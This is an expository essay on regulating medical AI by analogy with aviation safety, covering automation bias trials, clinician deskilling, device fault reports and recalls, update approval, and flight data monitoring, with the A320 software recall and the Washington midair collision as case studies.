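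| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This was a laboratory task, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good product's would be. It is hard to say how that affected the result, but frequent errors might have made the radiologists more careful, so they could miss an even larger share of the rare errors in ordinary practice.

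In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions helps clinicians. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients who had suddenly developed severe breathing problems, along with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. One of the biases was to diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

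Some clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray that supposedly explained the prediction. With these highlights, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference from the drop without them was small enough to be due to chance. The highlights could have exposed the bias, because they sometimes marked parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This result is a warning about the FDA's test, but the study did not try that test directly. Software that reads X-rays already counts as a device, and a written guideline may be easier to check than a coloured patch on an image.

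If the bias affected one case in five, the benefit and harm would be roughly equal, with a total gain of about 4 × 2.9 = 11.6 points on the other four cases and a loss of 11.3 points on the fifth. A model that misled clinicians less often would help on average, even if they rarely caught its mistakes. But the harm would fall on particular patients, in this example people aged 80 or over.

Randomised trials with language models show the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations given to one group. That group scored 73% and the other 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical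 adjustment.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. The training didn't prevent the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this trial, so doctors would see fewer wrong recommendations, but they may not catch a larger share of them.

Vaishya and Vaish cite another experiment, published in 2026, in which clinicians again became more accurate with correct AI recommendations and less accurate with incorrect ones.

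Trials without planted errors are more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through patient-management cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested 70 clinicians. The clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

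These results are compatible because doctors who tend to follow advice do better when most of it is good, but don't reliably catch bad advice. In Everett's trial, clinicians with AI did no better than the AI alone, so there is little sign that they removed its errors without adding their own. A safety assessment should therefore credit clinicians with catching errors only to the extent that tests with wrong advice support. These experiments supported far less credit than fault tree analysis would require for an independent monitor.

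### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A safeguard can also weaken with time. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021.

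Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers think the doctors probably became less attentive or skilled after getting used to the software. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustment missed.

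The study's results with AI also support this caution. After the software arrived, the examination date determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than without it in the same period but fewer than the 28.4% found before the software arrived. If doctors had only become dependent on the software, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Either their skills declined by more than the software could make up for, or something else lowered detection in both groups.

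Ong and colleagues reasonably say the result suggests a "potential dependency effect". In October 2026, Vaishya and Vaish presented falling detection as an observed pattern, but for colonoscopy they cited a review rather than a repeat of the Polish study. A more convincing experiment would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, then test both groups unaided on the same recorded examinations.

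### Recurrent training

Airlines send pilots back to the simulator throughout their careers, without waiting for proof that a particular pilot has lost skill. The EU requires 48 hours of this training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. Pilots practise engine failures and other emergencies that most of them will never meet in service. They are also encouraged to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the weather is good and the workload is low.

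Doctors have continuing education and, in many countries, periodic checks on their fitness to practise. Some specialties use simulators. But after qualifying, few have to show regularly that they can still make a diagnosis unaided or handle a failure of the software they use. Image reading has some exceptions. Ong and colleagues point to the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its photographs. British breast screening also gives its readers sets of difficult mammograms with known answers.

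Ong and colleagues want medicine to go further. They propose:

- a minimum amount of practice without AI, with the results serving as a benchmark for each clinician;
- limits on trainees' use of AI until they have learned the basic skills;
- simulated cases in which the AI is wrong, followed by a discussion of what the clinician did;
- unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine.

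They also adapt the rule that a pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disengage it, until the situation is clear again.

Unaided practice can harm patients if the AI would have helped them. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. On those figures, a clinic that read a tenth of its mammograms without AI would miss about seven more cancers for every 1,000 women who had one. Practice on old cases avoids this harm because the outcomes are already known. Doctors could also record their own opinion before they see the AI's, as Vaishya and Vaish recommend for trainees. This gives doctors some practice on every patient, and in Everett's trial it produced about the same accuracy as showing the AI's opinion first.

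Benchmarking from routine work is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before and 800 after. Test sets are quicker because they can contain many difficult cases, but people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. Surprise breaks from the tool would partly solve that, but a hospital should try them in simulation before it withdraws a useful tool from patients' care.

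Simulated AI failures are probably the most useful of the proposals. They would train clinicians and measure how often a typical user catches a typical error, a figure regulators currently lack. Developers could run these tests before approval, with ordinary clinicians, realistic time pressure and the other alerts found on a ward. Hospitals could later add errors from their own records.

Training can cover only the failures that someone has anticipated. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots had plenty of simulator time but no training on MCAS. No one has shown that practising with wrong AI advice makes clinicians better at catching it months later. Trying this training and measuring the result would be sensible, but it is too early to give a product a lower risk grade because its users have been trained this way.

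### Software that acts without a clinician

Some medical software affects patients without a clinician first checking its output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a general clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. Since no eye doctor would check each result, the developer had to show how the software performed on its own. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

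Utah began a bolder trial in January 2026. Under a temporary exemption from some state rules, a system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. It asks the patient questions and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The trial excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and a doctor originally chose the treatment. A pharmacist still dispenses the medicine but may know little about how the patient's health has changed.

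Doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before Doctronic's system acts alone. Even if they find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but planning treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement does not show that either plan was right.

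These figures may be acceptable for some drugs, because patients who can't get a renewal in time may stop taking a medicine they need, and busy doctors make mistakes too. But an assessment of the system can't rate a wrong renewal as less severe by assuming that a doctor will catch it. Continuing a skin cream for an extra month may do no harm, while continuing a drug that the kidneys remove could be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. The number of renewals that doctors check should therefore depend on the drug, and should be much higher than 250 for drugs where one mistake could kill a patient.

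## Fault reports, fleet-wide repairs and approved changes

Some design faults appear only after an aircraft has been in service for months or years. Aviation handles them through continued airworthiness, the duties and processes that keep an approved design safe throughout its service life. Airlines and manufacturers report faults, and the aviation authority estimates the danger to other aircraft of the same type. If the danger is serious, it orders a repair, and each airline must be able to prove that it has complied. Medicine also has fault reports and recalls, but people studying them usually don't know how often the product was used or which version was in use.

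### Fault reports

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The sky was clear, the air was smooth and the autopilot stayed engaged. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the official record in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa.

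US airlines must send the FAA a service difficulty report about certain failures, generally within four days. The eCFR's version of this rule for commuter and charter operators calls for the part involved and the apparent cause, such as wear, a crack, a design deficiency or a mistake by staff. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's report, which attributed the problem to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Technicians traced the fault through recorded flight data, replaced the computer, tested the system and returned it to service.

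That fixed one aircraft, but it didn't show whether a single computer had broken or every computer of the same design might do the same thing.

Manufacturers have their own reporting duty under the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. A US manufacturer must report a failure within 24 hours of determining that it is reportable, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. It need not report failures that improper maintenance caused or that someone else has already reported. Because the 24 hours begin only when the company makes its determination, a slow investigation can delay a report without missing the deadline. The rule also exempts foreign manufacturers' aircraft. Airbus, for example, reports to EASA, which allows 72 hours.

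### Calculating the risk to a fleet

The FAA must then decide whether the fault endangers the whole fleet and how long airlines can take to repair it. For large aircraft, its engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. Roughly, they multiply the hours the fleet will fly by the rate of the fault and by the chance that the fault causes a fatal accident.

Suppose 2,000 aircraft will each fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years, a total of 120 million hours. They share a fault that occurs once in 10 million hours, and one occurrence in ten causes a crash. Without a repair, the FAA should expect 12 occurrences and 1.2 crashes. If airlines repair the fleet at a steady pace over one year, the average aircraft flies with the fault for six more months, which adds up to 3 million hours across the fleet and 0.03 expected crashes. Finishing in three months would reduce expected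 crashes to 0.0075, but might ground aircraft while airlines wait for parts.

The FAA also considers the risk to an individual passenger, which can be high even when the total risk across the fleet is low. Ten old aircraft with a very dangerous fault may produce a low total because they fly so little, but the risk to each passenger would still be unacceptable.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be little more than guesses. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA calculated that the type could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the calculation. The FAA had correctly identified a serious danger,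 but it relied too heavily on pilots to control it until the software was ready.

A single event provides very little information about a rate. If a fault has happened once, the average number to expect over the same flying hours could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. In the A320 case, the authorities had one event as evidence, and the FAA based its published order on how bad the outcome could be, without giving a probability.

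### From one A320 to an emergency directive

After the JetBlue flight, investigators took the ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, in France. In late November, Airbus found a possible link between the incident and version L104 of the computers' software. The link was still unproven when Airbus decided to recall about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report.

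Three documents followed on 28 November:

1. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, told them to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.
2. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the change compulsory. It took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day and allowed an unrepaired aircraft up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.
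3. The FAA sent US owners and operators its own emergency directive, which adopted most of EASA's text by reference.

The FAA normally invites comments before it makes a rule. It skipped that step because the fault could move the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft, far enough to break its structure, which could lead to the loss of the aircraft. The agency issued the order within a month of the 100-foot descent that prompted it. It published the order and asked for comments in January, in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

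In its first public statement, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The SCSC (2026), a British club for safety engineers, describes the mechanism as a single-event upset, in which one energetic particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October, so most experts thought a cosmic ray more likely than a particle from the Sun.

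The software's response matters more than the precise source of the error, because cosmic rays strike aircraft all the time and designers are supposed to stop a single changed bit from moving the controls. EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update, and Airbus wrote that earlier versions were unaffected. The update had been approved, and Airbus links it to a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so a change meant to improve safety appears to have introduced a new danger.

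### Why the repair took days

By 1 December, airlines had fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft left to modify, according to Airbus (2025). The work went quickly mainly because a safe earlier version of the software already existed, so Airbus did not have to write a new one and the authorities did not have to assess it. A mechanic could install the earlier version, L103+, from a portable device called a data loader, connected by cable in the cockpit. Airbus allowed three hours of work per aircraft.

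Industry sources initially expected this to be enough for about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, according to Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole (2025), in *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. Some aircraft, mostly older ones, needed different hardware. Early estimates were about 1,000 aircraft, but the actual number was smaller.

Lucky timing also helped, because the alert reached many airlines in Europe and Asia as their short-haul aircraft were finishing for the day (Kelly, Ganapavaram and Hepher, 2025, *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall*). The Saudi airline Flyadeal repaired all 13 of its affected jets within about a day. But at least one large airline did not have enough data loaders, and Colombia's Avianca stopped selling tickets for flights until 8 December.

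Airbus also lacked an up-to-date list of which aircraft had L104, because airlines' reports of changes arrive late. The alert didn't include serial numbers, so despite aviation's good records, airlines spent part of the first day finding out which of their own aircraft it covered.

### Proof for each aircraft

Every version of the software has its own part number, which made the work easy to check. The mechanic read the numbers of both ELACs to see whether they contained L104. After loading L103+ into one computer, the mechanic read its number again before moving to the other. The airline then had a week to send Airbus a form reporting the work.

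US airlines must also record each directive that applies to an aircraft, and when and how they complied with it. An airline can ask the FAA to approve a different method of complying, but it cannot decide for itself that its aircraft are safe enough. The FAA estimated that the A320 directive covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. The labour would cost $255 per aircraft, not counting parts or cancelled flights.

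EASA kept adjusting the order as it learned more. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, clarified which computers were affected and let airlines install suitable replacements other than L103+. Airlines removed the suspect software before US investigators had established exactly what happened on the JetBlue flight. The accident investigation was still open when the official record was last updated.

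### Reports about medical devices

A US device manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they do not have to report malfunctions. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

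Someone has to connect the harm with the device before any of this can start. Everyone on the JetBlue flight knew that something had gone wrong, but when a sepsis alert fails to go off, the staff see only a patient who has become very ill. The hypothetical alert described earlier misses one in five patients with sepsis when it is working normally, so even a doctor who notices a missed alert has little reason to call it a malfunction. A sudden fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would be a serious fault, but each extra missed case would look like the ones the alert normally misses.

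In *More than algorithms* (2023), the first large study of machine-learning devices in MAUDE, Lyell, Wang and colleagues analysed 266 events from 2015 to October 2021. About 16% involved harm, and 66% were hazards that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% were problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm.

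The findings suggest that hospitals should monitor the equipment and people around a model as well as the model itself. They do not show that wrong predictions are rare. A blurred image or a failed upload is obvious to the person at the machine, so it is much more likely to be reported than a plausible wrong answer.

Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for 823 cleared devices that reached the US market between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for almost all the reports, so most devices had none. That could mean they were safe, that few hospitals used them, or that nobody recognised their mistakes. The group also criticised the database's categories, which focus on malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model's gradual loss of accuracy as patients change does not fit neatly into any of them.

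### AI in the operating room

Reuters investigated more recent reports in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which Tuoi Tre News reprinted. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious reports concerned the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so on the market. After the company Acclarent added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons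 about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. It added that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

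Manufacturers disputed other reports too. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that some of the other incidents were data display problems, and that no patient came to harm. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled fetal body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked it to do anything.

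An outsider can't settle these disagreements from the database. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame. Experts have to examine the device, its records and the patient's care. But about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main technical unit for such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to current and former employees. The US health department told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

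### Missing counts and missing versions

Annual reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in about three years) to 25 (100 in about four years). MAUDE contains no count of operations, so these figures cannot show whether reports per operation also rose. That rate would be unchanged if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, but would have more than quadrupled if they used it only twice as often. Publicity and lawsuits may also have encouraged people to report.

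The FAA has this denominator because airlines record flight hours. Engineers can therefore convert ten failures into a rate and compare it with the limit for that failure condition. Medical software could often provide a similar denominator easily, because it can count each scan it reads or each patient it scores. Regulators could require manufacturers to report those counts every quarter, along with the number of hospitals using the product.

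The software version is equally important, because without it the manufacturer can't tell whether the reports are concentrated in one version. Suppose that a mammography program generates 20 reports in a year, and 18 come from clinics using version 4.2. If version 4.2 processed 90% of the scans, 18 is the expected number. If it processed 10%, its reporting rate is 81 times that of the other versions, and the manufacturer should probably withdraw version 4.2 while investigating.

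A useful fault report would include the model version, the local settings and the date of the last retraining. The version number alone is not enough because two hospitals can run the same sepsis model with different thresholds, or train it on different patients, as Epic now recommends. The report should also preserve the inputs and the output, because the software may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

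### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is better evidence of a defect than a fault report, because the manufacturer or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) linked 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 to 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

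About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical testing, which suggests that companies found faults in service that a trial might have revealed earlier, though the study can't prove this. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be in more hospitals, or the companies may be under more pressure to sell quickly. They may also have more staff looking for defects, so some of the recalls may reflect better monitoring, and a product with no recalls is not necessarily safer than one with several.

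Recalls also bind hospitals less strictly than airworthiness directives bind airlines. The manufacturer sends a notice and checks how many customers have acted on it, but a hospital that overlooks the notice can usually keep using the product. This matters less for software that runs on the manufacturer's own servers, because the manufacturer can replace a faulty version everywhere in minutes without visiting each site. Where hospitals install and configure their own copies, the manufacturer needs the kind of list that Airbus lacked to carry out a recall.

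### Approving an update before it exists

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for every change to a certified design, and each approval covers a particular finished change. US rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or operation, and as major otherwise. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the altered aircraft still meets the requirements. Delegates can approve many changes on the FAA's behalf, and EASA lets approved design organisations approve some of their own.

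A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new clearance if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For lesser changes, it documents its reasoning and goes ahead. A developer that improves a model by retraining it on data from newer patients could therefore need a new submission each time. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. The FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

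For the hypothetical sepsis alert, a plan might allow the developer to retrain the model once a year on recent patients, using the same inputs. Before release, the new version would have to reach 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on records from several hospitals that were not used in training. If it reached 84% and 91%, it would miss 80 cases instead of 100 in the hospital from the earlier example, and raise 855 false alarms instead of 950. The developer could then release it without asking the FDA again. Using the model to score children, or adding nurses' written notes as an input, would fall outside the plan.

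Under aviation's approach, an authority or its delegate would review the retrained model. The FDA would have reviewed only the procedure that produced it, so the details of that procedure matter a great deal. If the test includes 500 sepsis cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 77% has about a 6% chance of scoring 80% or better. A developer who tried ten such models, each on a fresh sample, would have nearly an even chance of at least one passing. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 80%. It would also compare every version with the original rather than with the previous one.

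In the A320 case, L104 presumably worked well on almost every flight, and its vulnerability mattered only when something rare happened inside the computer. A retrained sepsis model can likewise score well on average but fail when a laboratory changes its units. Measuring accuracy on old records won't reveal that kind of fault unless the developer deliberately tests for it.

Developers should therefore release updates to a few hospitals first and keep the previous version so that they can reinstall it, as Airbus could with L103+. Going back is a little riskier in medicine, because the older model may no longer suit the hospital's patients or may need data in a format that the records system no longer uses. The plan should require the developer to keep testing the old version while it is the backup.

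With those conditions, advance approval is a sensible adaptation of aviation's rules. Requiring a full review every time a model is retrained would encourage manufacturers to leave outdated models in use, which can also harm patients. The case for advance approval is weaker when a change could alter who receives treatment, or when the manufacturer can't tell which hospitals are running which version.

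### The UK's planned reforms

Britain is now redesigning its rules around the whole life of a product. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, is the report of an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up. It makes 44 recommendations under three headings: proportionate regulation over the product's life, responsibility and safe management across the health system, and trust and transparency. According to HTN, a health technology news site, 65% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence wanted more done on surveillance after approval.

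The Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers when AI falls short of the standards patients expect, according to the government's summary, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in healthcare* (2026). It also recommends giving the public clearer information about AI products and keeping patients informed when AI is part of their care. The summary cites the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let people look up reported side effects of medicines, as a model for that information. A similar tool for AI would have MAUDE's main weakness unless it also showed how often people use each product.

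Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The MHRA promised draft guidance by the end of December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices as they adapt and improve. In 2027 it will consult on the Commission's first recommendation, about how to decide which AI products count as devices and which risk class they belong in. A full timetable, with responsibilities for each recommendation, is due by spring 2027.

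The government will also explore staged authorisation, which would let the health service use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while researchers collect more evidence. This could help with products that are hard to evaluate in advance. It would work best if, before any hospital used the product, the MHRA set the size of each stage, the evidence needed to move to the next and the results that would end the trial. Otherwise hospitals may come to depend on a tool before anyone knows whether it helps, and withdrawing it will be much harder than reinstalling older software on an A320.

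## Routine data monitoring after approval

Flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights, can reveal a dangerous pattern that no crew has noticed or reported. Hospitals can similarly use their own records to look for performance drift, a change in a model's accuracy after deployment. In both fields, monitoring does little good unless someone is required to act on the results.

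### From the recorder to the training department

US airlines monitor flight data voluntarily. In the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a filing from 2026, the agency counts 57 operators with an established programme and four awaiting approval. An airline that wanted to find landings flown too fast would work roughly like this:

1. **Recording.** Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, height, control positions and much else. A quick access recorder, separate from the crash-resistant one that accident investigators look for, stores the readings.
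2. **Transfer.** The aircraft sends the data over a wireless link, or a mechanic removes a memory card. Software on the ground converts the data into feet, knots and degrees.
3. **Thresholds.** The airline defines what counts as an event and how serious it is. For example, it might log a minor event if an aircraft is 10 knots above its target speed at 500 feet, and a serious one at 20 knots.
4. **Checking.** An analyst discards events that came from a faulty sensor.
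5. **Review.** A small team of safety staff and pilots looks for an explanation. At many airlines only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can find out who was flying and ask the crew what happened.
6. **Corrective action.** The airline changes its training, procedures or maintenance, or asks air traffic control to change something. If the events continue, the airline has to look for the cause again.

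A gust may cause a single fast approach. But if fast approaches to one runway rise from 2% to 6% of landings after a change in the arrival route, the new route is a more likely cause than the pilots. Some software shows the full range of speeds, so analysts can see speeds rising before many flights exceed the limit. The airline reviews these trends with the FAA at least once a quarter, and the agency's inspectors check whether the corrections have worked.

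Pilots would have good reason to oppose this monitoring if the data could end their careers. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline can run a programme without approval, but it then loses this protection, according to the agency's advice to airlines, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*. Congress also lets the FAA withhold voluntarily supplied safety data from the public.

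Those rules restrain the government rather than the employer, so airlines and pilots' unions usually make their own agreements about who can see a crew's identity and when the company may use the data. A hospital that recorded how often each doctor ignored an alert would need a similar agreement. The confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check what an airline found or whether it did anything about it.

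### Pooling data across airlines

One airline may use a particular runway only a few times a day, so the airline alone could take years to recognise a problem there. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA runs with the industry, combines data from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed, which ASIAS says is meant to encourage them to take part. The programme adds radar, weather and airport data, and gives members dashboards for comparing their own event rates with other airlines'.

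The programme grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, which required competitors to cooperate. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) traces this cooperation to a group of industry, labour and government organisations that formed in 1997 and decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. The article, written by an air travel safety researcher, suggests a similar group for AI companies.

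ASIAS is better at finding slow trends than sudden faults. It does not evaluate individual events, and its data can arrive late. PSA, a member airline that lost an aircraft over Washington in January 2025, reported waiting three to six months for its data to appear on the dashboards.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA regional jet about to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to the runway. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives counts of earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. ASIAS analysts took these counts from radar data covering 944,179 airline operations between October 2021 and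 December 2024.

| Aircraft closer than | Encounters | Average per month | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 operations |
| 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 operations |
| 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,000 operations |

In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the FAA could have used these data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep their distance by eye, and the counts include those encounters, so 15,214 is less alarming than it sounds. The 85 encounters in the bottom row are harder to excuse. They happened about twice a month, and the airliner was arriving in every one.

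The FAA and the airlines had been monitoring the airport, but they relied heavily on a measure that could not detect this danger. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. To prevent nuisance warnings, it withholds these commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground, and the helicopters passed beneath arriving airliners at around that height or lower. ASIAS had used the commands to identify some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, but could not detect risk closer in. Washington even looked better than average by this measure, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. The system also gives a milder "traffic" warning at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save those warnings for analysis.

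Radar gave a better view, but the people with access to it were looking for other things. One FAA program scores encounters for risk and sends the riskiest to reviewers. It produced 874 reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the reviews were subjective and dealt largely with whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA used a second radar system mainly to study traffic efficiency. Analysts who examined its data after the crash found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Even a helicopter at the limit over the river's east bank would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach.

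The Army could have found the altitude problem itself, but it had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters. Defense Department policy required such a programme, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. PSA monitored its flights but had no access to either set of radar data.

### Data without a duty to act

Some controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without any of this analysis. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members of the group recalled that senior managers did not explain why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, partly because, it said, "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

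The NTSB's summary of its findings, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes in the probable cause the FAA's failure to review its routes and data and to act on such recommendations. It lists poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. Better sharing might have helped, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' warnings. But the managers who received the controllers' proposals already had the most important information.

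The controllers had identified the location before the crash, so picking the right measure depends less on hindsight here than it usually does after an accident, when everyone knows which airport and route to examine. The remedy was not difficult, and the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks after the crash.

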